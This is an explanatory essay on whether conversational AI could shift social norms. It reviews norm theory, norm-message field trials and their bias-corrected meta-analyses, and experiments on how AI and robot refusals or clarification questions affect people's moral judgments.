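# Can conversational AI shift human social norms through millions of small interactions?

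## What social norms are and how people learn them

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they believe enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Examples include queuing, tipping and keeping a friend's secret. These rules are not laws, and people punish violations informally, through gossip, ridicule or snubs. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) stresses in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that norms, unlike physical objects such as chairs, exist only while people collectively believe in them.

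Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text. People ask them for recipes and code, and also for advice about partners, bosses and parents, where norms apply. For example, a user who suspects a partner of an affair might ask for help reading the partner's private messages. The chatbot might explain how, decline, sympathise, or say that many people have done the same. Whether millions of these small exchanges could change a norm depends on whether they change what people believe about one another, which is separate from changing people's own opinions.

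### Bicchieri's definition

Bicchieri's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets it out, rests on a conditional preference. A person prefers to follow the rule if that person holds two beliefs about the people who matter in the situation:

- an empirical expectation, that enough of them follow the rule;
- a normative expectation, that enough of them expect others to follow it too, and may punish those who do not.

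The number of other people who must follow a norm before someone will follow it too varies with the person and the norm. One household may sort its recycling as long as half the street does, while another may stop when a few neighbours stop.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why these beliefs matter. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes what the players want. A player who expects the other to cooperate, and who thinks the other expects the same in return, now prefers to cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each player believes about the other. The encyclopedia gives the example of an honest community into which a large group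 of thieves moves. Once the residents stop expecting honesty, they lose their reason to be honest themselves, even though nobody has argued against honesty.

The same condition distinguishes social norms from habits, conventions and moral rules. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, which a person would keep up whatever others did. Putting the fork to the left of the plate and using a particular sign language are conventions, which people follow because matching others directly serves their own interest. Following a social norm usually means giving something up. A moral rule, in Bicchieri's sense, binds a person regardless of what others do. Nobody else paying is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but a soldier cannot excuse an atrocity by saying that all the other soldiers took part.

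A user who would not read their partner's messages even if every other couple snooped is acting on a moral conviction, so learning what other people do should not change their behavior. If the user holds back because most people do and because friends would be appalled, they are following a social norm.

Experiments that measure both expectations support the account. In one by Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player could propose to split $10 evenly with another, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between those two options. Most participants believed that most others considered both the even split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know they had done so. When the other player could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, keeping $8 became the most common choice. Proposers still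 knew what others thought fair, but they could now act against it without being detected. People who read a partner's messages also usually do so in secret, so the norm against it influences behavior less than the level of disapproval would suggest.

Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013) define norms differently from Bicchieri, requiring that a significant proportion of a group hold the relevant attitude and that a significant proportion know this. A chatbot that changed enough private opinions would therefore remove one of their conditions for a norm, whereas on Bicchieri's definition the norm could survive until people's beliefs about each other changed too. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, rejects defining norms through individuals' attitudes and preferences, and treats Bicchieri's theory as the main example of this approach. Whoever is right, Bicchieri's definition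 has the practical advantage that researchers can ask people about both expectations and see whether the answers change.

### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists make a similar distinction. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls what most people do the descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. People follow descriptive norms because what everyone is doing is probably sensible and copying it saves thought, whereas they follow injunctive norms to gain social rewards or avoid social punishments.

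Their best-known experiment took place in a hospital parking garage, with 139 people returning to their cars. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, and had tucked a handbill under each car's windshield wiper. On the littered floor, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, against 11% on the clean one. Half the drivers had first seen someone working for the researchers drop a handbill, which drew attention to the floor. Among these drivers, the gap was wider, at 54% against 6%. The general disapproval of littering was the same throughout, and only the evidence of what other people did changed.

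The evidence is weaker for Cialdini and colleagues' prediction that a single litterer on a clean floor would make others litter less, by reminding them how clean everyone else had kept it. Littering fell from 14% to 6%, but the drop was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to litter.

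People also infer what others approve of from what others commonly do. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies that told 2,671 participants how common or uncommon various behaviours were. Participants revised both their beliefs about what others approve of and their own moral judgments. So a chatbot's remark that plenty of people check a partner's phone could make the behaviour seem acceptable, even if the chatbot expresses no approval.

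### Beliefs about others and personal opinions

A perceived norm is a person's belief, true or false, about what others do or approve of. A personal attitude is what the person thinks is right, apart from what others think. Surveys on snooping show how easily the two get mixed up. Pew Research Center's *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (2020) reports on a survey of 4,860 U.S. adults from October 2019, before the present generation of chatbots. The survey asked for their own view on whether it is acceptable to look through a partner's cellphone without that person's knowledge, "regardless of whether you would do it yourself." 42% answered never, 28% rarely, 21% sometimes and 8% always. Among adults with a partner, 34% had done it.

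Added together, those answers estimate the real injunctive norm, and the 34% estimates the descriptive norm, at least to the extent that people admit to snooping. Neither figure measures a perceived norm. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask respondents how many adults in a hundred they think would call snooping acceptable, and how many they think have done it.

When people's own attitudes conflict with the norms they perceive, their behaviour often follows the perceived norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Warner and DeFleur (1969), who found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society told them to do, and less on what they personally thought they should do. Studies of AI, however, tend to measure attitudes. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed chatbot users over time, reports on "norms around chatbots". By the end, participants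 agreed more readily that it was acceptable for people to seek friendship from a chatbot (an average rise of 0.47 on the study's scale) and to share intimate information with an AI system (0.74). These are changes in what participants themselves found acceptable, and they may or may not have come to believe that their colleagues would agree.

"Others" rarely means everybody. The psychologists Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif developed the idea of a reference group, which *Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) describes as the group whose opinions and behaviour matter to a person. Bicchieri imagines a motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna and would be offended by a member who didn't. What the rest of the town wears makes no difference to them. In the example of the partner's messages, the reference group might be the user's friends, other couples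 of the same age, or people of the same faith. When a chatbot talks about "most people", the user has to guess which group it means.

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes an early demonstration by Daniel Katz at Syracuse University. White fraternity members told Katz privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most of them consistently voted to keep minorities out. Most members were in favour of admission but believed they were in the minority. Miller concludes that a widespread change in private attitudes is not enough to change a norm, because the group must also recognise that the change has happened. Chatbots could therefore win over many users and still leave a norm in place. They could also weaken a norm by persuading people that others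 no longer care about it, even if everyone's own opinion stayed the same.

### Where people get their picture of a norm

Few people ever see a survey of their reference group, so they infer its norms from the evidence they encounter. Tankard and Paluck, in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016), name three sources of this evidence: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. They add that the beliefs people form this way rarely match how those around them behave.

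Some people influence perceptions of social norms more than others. Prentice and Paluck describe an experiment in which researchers mapped school social networks, found the students who received the most attention, and worked with them to reduce conflict and publicise their opposition to it. Other students' ideas of what the school tolerated changed, and administrative records showed less conflict. Conspicuous people can also give a false impression of what others think. According to a 1972 study that Miller cites, students at Vassar College overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal students and faculty were also the most vocal.

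A chatbot resembles an individual in that the user sees it help or refuse to help with snooping through a partner's messages. But it has no partner of its own and no standing among the user's friends, and people seem to judge its conduct a little differently. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants considered the same action most appropriate whether a human or an LLM divided the money, but their ratings of appropriateness still differed between the two. An economic game is very different from relationship advice, but if people apply partly separate standards to an AI, the user can infer little about what a friend would do from the AI's willingness to help with snooping.

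Home energy reports, which show a household how its consumption compares with that of similar neighbours, are a successful use of group summaries. Households use less energy even after the reports stop. Prentice and Paluck think the reports work because people cannot check them. People normally treat a claim about a norm as a hypothesis and test it against what they see and hear, but they cannot see their neighbours' consumption. They also rarely see others reading a partner's messages, so a false claim about how many people do this could last for years. They would soon notice a false claim about how many people tip, because they can see others tipping in restaurants.

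Chatbots produce sentences that look like summaries of a group, and these may well be right. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that AI models predict everyday norms better than individual people do. But while an energy report draws on consumption records from particular homes, a chatbot's claim about "most people" has no stated sample, place or date unless the chatbot looks up a survey and quotes it. Without those details, the user can't tell whether the claim describes the right group.

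Institutions signal norms through what they permit, forbid or endorse. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that perceived public support for same-sex marriage rose after the 2015 US Supreme Court ruling. A company sets rules for its chatbot, so a refusal can look like an official position. But unlike a court ruling, which is public and the same for everyone, a chatbot's replies are private and vary with the wording of the request, and a user cannot know what replies other people received. Farrell and colleagues (2025), cited in *Technohybridism* (2026), compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Print is perhaps the most useful comparison, because a newspaper can carry gossip about a neighbour, a poll and a court ruling on the same page without being any of these itself, and readers have had a long time to learn to tell them apart.

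### From one reply to a changed norm

For a conversation with a chatbot about a partner's messages to change a norm, the chatbot's reply must first change what the user believes others do or approve of. The user must then act differently, and other people must notice and change their beliefs too. Each of these steps needs separate evidence.

The reply is the easiest part to study because researchers can send many versions of the request to many chatbots and count how often the chatbots help, refuse or make claims about other people. The versions should match what users really ask, since a frightened user and a jealous one may get different answers.

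To test whether replies change a user's belief, researchers would randomly assign people to different replies, then ask what they believe about a named reference group, separately from their own opinion. In a method devised by Krupka and Weber (2013) and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants rate how appropriate an action is and earn money for matching the most common rating, which gives them a reason to report what they think the group thinks. Researchers often don't test for this change in belief. Norm nudges, for example, are messages that try to change behaviour by telling people what others do or approve of. Bicchieri (2023), in *Norm nudging and twisting preferences*, observes that work on these nudges often concentrates on the change in behaviour and gives less attention to the inferences people draw from the message.

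Behaviour can change for reasons other than norms. A user who learns how to open someone else's locked phone may snoop more simply because they now can. A fair test of the effect of norms would give every user the same practical help and vary only the information about other people. It would also need a better measure than self-reports, because many people disapprove of snooping and users may not admit to it.

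Even when people change their behavior, others may not notice, so beliefs about what is common may stay the same. The Association for Psychological Science, covering its own convention, described a study of a film about reporting corruption. Viewers reported corruption themselves but kept quiet about it, and so they believed that most corruption still went unreported, even where people in their own communities were reporting it. Snooping is at least as private, and a decision not to snoop leaves no trace. Other people would mostly learn of a change through talk, for instance when a user tells a friend that the chatbot said there was nothing wrong with snooping. Researchers would therefore need to look for evidence in what friends and partners have seen or heard.

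Testing the last link requires measuring people who did not have the conversation. Researchers could compare the norms that non-users perceive in two kinds of group, those where many members consult a chatbot and those where few do, ideally after assigning access at random. Showing that users carry a habit over from machines to people would not establish this link. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly argues that such carryover alone does not establish institutions.

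If a large share of a group asks a conversational AI similar questions and gets similar answers, their beliefs can shift in the same direction without anyone noticing what the others think. They will still lack common knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone knows. Other people can also reinforce or weaken the new belief. A user who has come to think that snooping is normal will sooner or later mention it to a friend, and the friend's reaction will be further evidence of whether it is.

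## What happened when researchers told people what others do

A chatbot's remark about what most people do is a norm nudge, which researchers spent decades testing with cards, letters and posters before chatbots existed. Those trials give a rough idea of how much one such remark can change people's behavior. The best-known trials report clear effects, but when reviewers pool the trials and adjust for results that were probably never published, the average effect is near zero.

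### Towels in a hotel

Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, hung cards in the bathrooms of 190 rooms at a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest. Some cards asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Others added that almost 75% of guests who were asked to reuse their towels did so. Room attendants recorded that 35.1% of guests reused a towel after the environmental card and 44.1% after the card about other guests. The analysis covered only 433 guests, and the difference was at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

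A second experiment in the same hotel, with 1,595 observations, compared cards that mentioned different groups of people. Towel reuse was 37.2% with the environmental card and 44.5% across the four cards that mentioned other people. The most effective card said that 75% of the guests "who stayed in this room" had taken part, and it led to 49.3% reuse. The other three, which mentioned fellow citizens, men and women, or hotel guests in general, led to between 40.9% and 44.0%.

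This is odd, because hardly anyone identifies with the previous occupants of room 313. When the researchers asked a separate group of 53 people how important various identities were to them, being a guest in a particular room scored 1.96 out of 7. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that people have learned to follow the norms of the place they are in, since these are usually the most useful, and keep doing so even when the place has no bearing on how they should act.

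### Electricity and the neighbours

For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left messages on their doors. Each message gave the household's recent use and the neighbourhood average. For a random half of the households, they also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more.

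Heavy users who received only the comparison cut their use from 21.47 to 20.25 kilowatt-hours a day, while light users increased theirs from 10.38 to 11.27. Researchers call this increase a boomerang or backfire effect. People treat the average as a standard and move towards it from either side, so a message meant to restrain some people also shows others that they have been restraining themselves more than they need to. Light users who also got a happy face barely changed, from 10.34 to 10.58. The face signalled that others approved, which added an injunctive norm to the descriptive one.

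The backfire is harder to judge because every household in the study received a message. A household that happens to use very little electricity in one fortnight will probably use more in the next, even without a message, so some of the rise among light users could be a return to normal. That would not explain why the happy face made a difference, since use should have risen equally in both groups of light users. But the main tests compared each group with its own earlier use, which is weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the two groups directly.

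Much larger trials did not reproduce the backfire. *Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed randomised trials of Opower's home energy reports, covering 600,000 US households. On average, electricity use fell by 2.0% overall, by 6.3% among the heaviest-using tenth of households and by 0.3% among the lightest-using tenth. The reports also expressed approval or disapproval, but Allcott found that the different ratings did little to keep light users from using more.

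A 2% saving is worth having. Allcott estimates that it would take a short-run price rise of 11 to 20% to achieve the same. Measured against the differences between households, though, it is tiny. The San Marcos households averaged about 15 kilowatt-hours a day with a standard deviation of 7.1, so a 2% cut there would be about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, or a Cohen's d of roughly 0.04. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.)

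The reports also contained energy-saving tips, and households received them repeatedly, whereas a single remark in a chat is more like one report. Allcott's earlier *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2009), which covers 80,000 households in Minnesota, found that savings faded between reports among households that received them quarterly. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social policies, households whose reports stopped after two years went on saving about 2%, while those that continued to receive them saved 50 to 60% more than that.

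### Husbands in Riyadh

The towel and energy trials measured behaviour but not people's beliefs about others. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured both in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. Each session had about 30 men from the same part of the city, and on average each man knew 15 of the others.

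In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked each man to guess how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low, an example of pluralistic ignorance. In a later national survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. These men misjudged the others most, which may explain why the misperception lasted.

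The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the men who had not seen the figure, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had seen it. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated support, as the others were already more likely to sign their wives up.

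Three to five months later, the men who had seen the figure still believed that more of their neighbours approved. They reported that 16% of their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% among men who had not seen the figure. The study was too small to show whether more wives were employed.

It seems unlikely that these results came from a change in the men's own opinions. Most of the men already approved, and the effect was the same size when Bursztyn and colleagues looked only at those who had approved from the start. However, the researchers did not ask for the men's opinions again after showing them the figures, so they could not rule this out completely.

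They also ran an experiment with about 300 women looking for temporary survey work. Each could choose between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Among women who were told nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women who first learned that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home, and the company's records show that more of these women turned up for the job.

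### What the pooled trials show

Experiments that find an effect may be more likely to become famous. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised trials of norm messages about health, with 85,759 participants. The trials covered topics such as diet, vaccination and doctors' prescribing, but not student drinking, which has a large literature of its own. The average effect was a d of 0.14 (given as 0.1 in the abstract). If half of a group already did something, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 56%. After correction for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.01, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.09.

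Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish a success than a failure. If twenty teams each test a useless poster on a few dozen people, chance alone will hand some of them an encouraging result. If only those teams publish, a reviewer who averages the published trials will conclude that the poster works. The correction goes roughly like this:

1. Reviewers record each trial's effect and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have thrown the result. Small trials have large standard errors.
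2. They check whether small trials report bigger effects than large ones. Chance should push small trials up as often as down, so a surplus of high results suggests that some low ones went unpublished.
3. They estimate what the average would be without that gap. One method works out how much more likely a successful trial is to be published and reweights the results accordingly. Another draws a line through the effects plotted against their standard errors, then reads off the value for an imaginary trial with no error at all.
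4. They average the answers from many such models, including some with no publication bias and some with no true effect, and give more weight to the models that predict the data better.

Suppose, for example, that trials with a standard error of 0.3 find an average d of 0.36, and trials with a standard error of 0.1 find an average d of 0.12. A straight line through those points reaches an effect of zero at a standard error of zero, so the best guess is that the message has no effect.

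The weakness of this method is that small trials can have larger effects for reasons other than bias. A researcher running a trial in one cafeteria can make sure that the signs are up, while a national programme can't. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also found that the trials with the lowest risk of bias had a larger average effect (0.19 before correction) than the rest, which suggests that poor research didn't produce the whole effect. One precise trial also had a much larger effect than the others, with a d of 0.99. It tested an intensive media campaign against drink-driving that ran across a whole US state for 15 months, whereas most of the others tested a single message or letter.

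Trials on the environment follow a similar pattern. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to change behaviour without payments or rules. The average effect fell from 0.093 to zero after correction for bias. Only some of these studies tested norm messages, but the average for the 32 estimates of social comparison, which includes telling people how they compare with others, fell from 0.077 to 0.008, and the average for the 18 estimates of towel reuse fell from 0.168 to 0.023. The overall result was inconclusive when Hardaker and colleagues left out the models that fit a line through the effects, so the estimate of zero depends partly on treating the larger effects in small trials as bias.

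Researchers have been having the same argument about nudges in general, which include default options and portion sizes as well as norm messages. *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, traces the dispute. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 estimates and found an average effect size (d) of 0.43. Two other teams corrected the same data for publication bias and got −0.01 and 0.04.

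| Evidence | Average d before correction | After correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm messages on health | 0.14 | 0.01 | Papakonstantinou and colleagues |
| Behavioural interventions on climate | 0.093 | 0.000 | Hardaker and colleagues |
| Social comparison, within the climate set | 0.077 | 0.008 | Hardaker and colleagues |
| Towel reuse, within the climate set | 0.168 | 0.023 | Hardaker and colleagues |
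| Nudges of all kinds | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.04 | Replication Index |

Replication Index argues that some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The two corrections assume that true effects are spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero would mean that a great many harmful nudges exist and went unpublished. Perhaps there are few harmful nudges, and most nudges do next to nothing while a minority work well. The published data can't show which explanation is right. The blog's own method, which uses only positive results, gives an average of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

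That figure is too optimistic as a forecast for a new message, because it averages only the positive results and a new message may fail. Trials where failures couldn't be left out of the results are a better guide. Shaon Lahiri and Paulius Yamin, writing for a centre on social norms at the University of Pennsylvania, cite an analysis of the trials run by two US "nudge units", teams that test nudges on government services. Across programmes covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points.

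### Why some messages work

All sides of the dispute accept that effects vary from one message to another, and the trials offer some clues about why.

Telling people what others do can only correct a belief that was wrong. In Riyadh, learning the true figure had no effect on men who had not underestimated it. This may partly explain the weak results of campaigns against student drinking, which tell students that their peers drink less than they think. The University of Pennsylvania researchers cite a review of 66 such studies that found little or no evidence of benefit. Schultz and colleagues point out that between a fifth and a half of students, depending on the survey, underestimate how much their peers drink, and for them an accurate figure is a reason to drink more. Lahiri and Yamin also describe a German supermarket where sales of sustainable seafood fell after it told shoppers how many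 people bought it. Shoppers who read that 28% of people buy something also learn that most don't.

People also have to notice the message and believe it. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a review on the meat-reduction blog Regression to the Meat, covers trials of messages saying that more and more people are eating less meat. Most of the trials found no detectable effect. After one eight-week campaign of banners, posters and floor stickers in workplace cafeterias, researchers interviewed 155 customers. Only 67 remembered seeing any of the material, and three could correctly recall what it said about other people. Customers who do notice a claim that meat is going out of fashion may not believe it if they see the people around them still eating meat.

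The effect also depends on the group, though the towel experiments make it hard to say which group will influence people most. The guests responded to people who had been in exactly their situation, and the Saudi men to neighbours, many of whom they knew by name. Citing a group can also have the opposite effect. Regression to the Meat describes a German experiment in which researchers told university students that most of their peers were vegetarian and would observe their next meal. This had no effect overall, but the men ate more meat.

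Finally, the behaviour has to be easy enough to change that a new belief about what others do can change it. Hanging up a towel takes little effort, and the Saudi men gave up a $5 gift card. Regression to the Meat reports a study in which Americans read opinion pieces about the growing number of people cutting back on meat. Those whose article encouraged them to cut down reported eating 7 to 9% less meat over at least five months. Those encouraged to give it up altogether reported a drop of 2 to 4%, which was not statistically significant.

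For most messages, nobody knows which of these conditions failed. Of the 89 health trials, only 10 asked participants what they believed about others before giving them the message, and only 17 checked that participants had understood it or were aware of it. When a trial finds no change in behaviour, the message may have failed to change beliefs, or beliefs may have changed without affecting behaviour. Weikertová and colleagues (2024) separated the two in a set of web experiments that told people about the trend towards meatless eating. Regression to the Meat reports that participants' perceptions of the trend changed, but their preference for vegetarian meals hardly changed (d = 0.07).

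### What to expect from a chatbot's remark

Suppose a user is thinking of reading a partner's messages, and the chatbot mentions that about a third of people in relationships have looked through a partner's phone, which is close to what Pew found in 2019. That would give a user who thought almost nobody did it a reason to feel less ashamed, and one who thought everybody did it a reason to hesitate. Across many users, the two effects would partly cancel. If the chatbot adds that most people disapprove, the San Marcos result suggests that this might stop the figure from encouraging anyone, but the Opower trials give less reason to expect that.

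The remark meets the other conditions fairly well. The user asked about this subject and will probably read the answer, unlike most of the people who walked past the cafeteria posters. Looking at an unlocked phone takes a minute, and people seldom discuss how often they do it, so many users may be as wrong about their peers as the men in Riyadh were. Credibility is harder to predict. The Saudi men saw a count of answers just given by people in the same room, and a chatbot can rarely offer similar evidence.

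The best starting guess is that a single remark to a typical user has an average effect close to zero, and perhaps changes an easy behaviour by one or two percentage points. An effect like the 9 points in Riyadh is possible where most users share the same mistaken belief, trust the correction and can easily act on it. These guesses are based on studies of printed messages, and conversations may work differently.

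They do show how large a chatbot experiment would need to be. If 34% of users would otherwise snoop, a trial with 500 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a 9-point change. Detecting a 1.4-point change as reliably would take about 18,000 people in each group.

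## What people infer when an AI complies or refuses

A chatbot can change what a user believes about other people without mentioning them. If it refuses to help read a partner's messages, the user might conclude that most people would disapprove, or just that the chatbot's maker is worried about lawsuits. If it helps, the request may start to seem normal, even if the chatbot never expresses approval. Researchers have hardly tested these inferences with chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from research on court rulings, laws and robots.

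### Courts and laws as signals

People sometimes treat an institution's decision as evidence of public opinion. Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves and found that perceived support for same-sex marriage rose after the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, but respondents' own attitudes did not change. In a separate experiment, telling some participants that a favourable ruling was likely made both their perceptions of norms and their personal attitudes more supportive.

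The surveys had no comparison group, because the whole country heard about the ruling at once. Respondents also saw the celebrations and the news coverage, which may have influenced their perception of public opinion as much as the ruling did.

Perceived norms can also fail to follow an institution's decision. Clark and colleagues found that they moved away from the Supreme Court's position after its 2022 ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. One possible explanation is that many people already thought the Court was out of step with the public, so they had no reason to treat its decision as a guide to what others believed. The protests that followed would have suggested that many people disagreed with the ruling.

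Laws can have a similar effect to rulings. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) ran experiments with about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China, and compared how socially appropriate people considered actions on either side of a legal limit. The exact position of a limit is partly arbitrary. If a speed limit is 70, for example, driving at 71 is hardly more dangerous than at 69, so a sudden drop in approval between the two probably comes from the law itself. They concluded that laws can change social norms.

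A refusal can work like a ruling only if the user sees it as a deliberate decision about that kind of act, made by people whose views resemble those of the user's reference group. Both conditions are doubtful. A chatbot's replies vary with the wording of a request, so a refusal may reflect an unlucky phrase rather than a decision. A user who thinks technology companies are prudish, or care more about their reputation than about right and wrong, can dismiss a refusal much as many Americans seem to have dismissed the abortion ruling.

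### The reasons a chatbot gives

What a user infers should also depend on the reason given for the refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models and sorted the refusals by reason. The table uses invented replies to illustrate their four categories in the example of a partner's messages.

| Reason | Example | What the user could infer about other people |
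|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Very little |
| Inability | "I have no access to other people's phones." | Nothing, since the chatbot might have helped if it could |
| Company policy | "My guidelines don't allow this." | That the company objects, perhaps for legal reasons |
| Ethics | "This would violate your partner's privacy." | That the act is wrong, so many people probably disapprove |

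Most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons. An ethical reason implies that the act itself is wrong, while a policy reason implies that the chatbot has to follow a rule someone else imposed. A user who hears that snooping is a betrayal of trust therefore has more reason to expect disapproval from friends than one who hears about guidelines. But an ethical reason is a claim about right and wrong, so the user also has to assume that most people agree with it.

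The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with another 4%. These rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots refuse to help with snooping, because Li and colleagues chose requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and many everyday dilemmas about relationships would not get that label.

If an AI refuses by saying it is unable to do something, people may even infer that the act is acceptable, a possibility that Hanson, Briggs and colleagues raise about robots in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*. They showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Participants chose among four refusals, which gave a moral reason, a practical reason, both or neither. They picked a refusal that included the moral reason in 258 of 291 choices,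 and one that gave only the practical reason in 13. Some participants wanted the robot to say clearly that the request was wrong, and one objected that its ability to throw things should not be the deciding factor.

These are preferences about how a robot should talk. They don't show that people who heard the practical reason found throwing coffee at someone more acceptable.

### The robot that asked "which one?"

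The closest test of whether an AI's apparent willingness changes moral judgments is a 2019 experiment by Jackson and Williams, reported in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. They were concerned that when robots received an ambiguous spoken command, their software asked for clarification before checking whether the command was acceptable. A robot that heard "punch Sean" and knew two Seans would ask which one. The question implied that the robot was willing to punch somebody, even if its software would have blocked the punch later, because people usually ask only for information they need.

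Jackson and Williams recruited 60 Americans online and excluded two who failed an attention check. Participants first read that robots should behave ethically, for example by not deliberately damaging property. They then watched a short video in which a person greeted Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. Pepper told the person that an experiment was still running on one of the laboratory's computers, which established that the computers mattered.

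Next, participants answered two questions on seven-point scales:

- whether they believed it would be morally permissible for the robot to knock over one of the computers;
- whether they believed the robot would think so.

Each participant then watched one of two ten-second videos. In the video shown to 29 of them, the person asked the robot to inspect the computer, and the robot asked whether to inspect the left one or the right one. In the video shown to the other 29, the person asked the robot to knock over the computer, and the robot asked which of the two to knock over. Everyone then answered the same two questions again.

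People who saw the second exchange came to judge the act more permissible than did those who saw the robot asked to inspect a computer, by about one standard deviation (1.03). The 95% credible interval ran from roughly 0.5 to 1.6, meaning that, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies in that range. Ratings of what the robot would consider permissible changed by about the same amount.

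That effect is much larger than the average d of 0.14 for norm messages on health. But changing a rating a few seconds after a video takes little effort, while most of the health trials asked people to change their behavior. The initial ratings were also near the bottom of the scale, with an average somewhere between 1.8 and 2.6 out of 7, so a participant could rate the act as more permissible than before and still consider it wrong.

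Jackson and Williams describe the result as a weakening of moral norms, but they measured participants' own moral judgments. They didn't ask what participants thought other people would approve of, so the study can't show whether a perceived norm changed. The question was also about what the robot could permissibly do, and someone might decide that a robot may knock over a computer without concluding that a person may. Similarly, a user might think it fine for a chatbot to explain how phone passcodes work but wrong to use the explanation on a partner's phone.

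#### The person's request as another explanation

The two groups saw different requests from the person as well as different replies from the robot, and Jackson and Williams concede that the request may have caused the change. Someone who calmly asks a robot to knock over a laboratory computer seems to have a reason, and viewers might have assumed that the computer was broken or no longer needed. They could have assumed this even if the robot had said nothing. Jackson and Williams also mention that the second group heard about knocking over a computer more often, and that the repetition alone might have made it seem less shocking.

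Their earlier studies, in which people read a dialogue and imagined giving the command themselves, got similar results. Jackson and Williams suggest that bystanders may be as susceptible as the person talking to the robot. If this held for chatbots, it would matter for norms, since people often show their conversations to others. But the earlier studies, like the 2019 one, compared a harmful request with a harmless one, so the request itself could have affected the results.

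A later experiment separated the two. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) showed all 80 participants a person alone in the office with Pepper asking it to steal a cash box. One group saw the robot ask whether the person meant the green box or the red one, while the other saw it say that it could not steal either box because stealing was forbidden. Participants who saw the refusal judged it less permissible for the robot to steal the box. The data were 18.7 times more likely if the refusal group's ratings were truly lower than if the reply made no difference, which is strong evidence by the usual conventions.

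The request was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But participants gave no ratings before the video, and no group saw the request without a reply, so the experiment can't show whether the robot's question made theft seem more acceptable, the refusal made it seem less acceptable, or both. Jackson and Williams therefore conclude that their new refusal either reinforced the norm against stealing or at least avoided weakening it.

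The refusal also gave participants information that the question didn't. A robot that calls stealing "forbidden" reveals something about its own rules, and participants were judging whether that robot could permissibly steal, so some may have been repeating what it had just told them. The video of the question also ended before the robot would have refused to take the box. Jackson and Williams doubt that a later refusal would have removed the difference, but they didn't test this.

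#### From robots to chatbots

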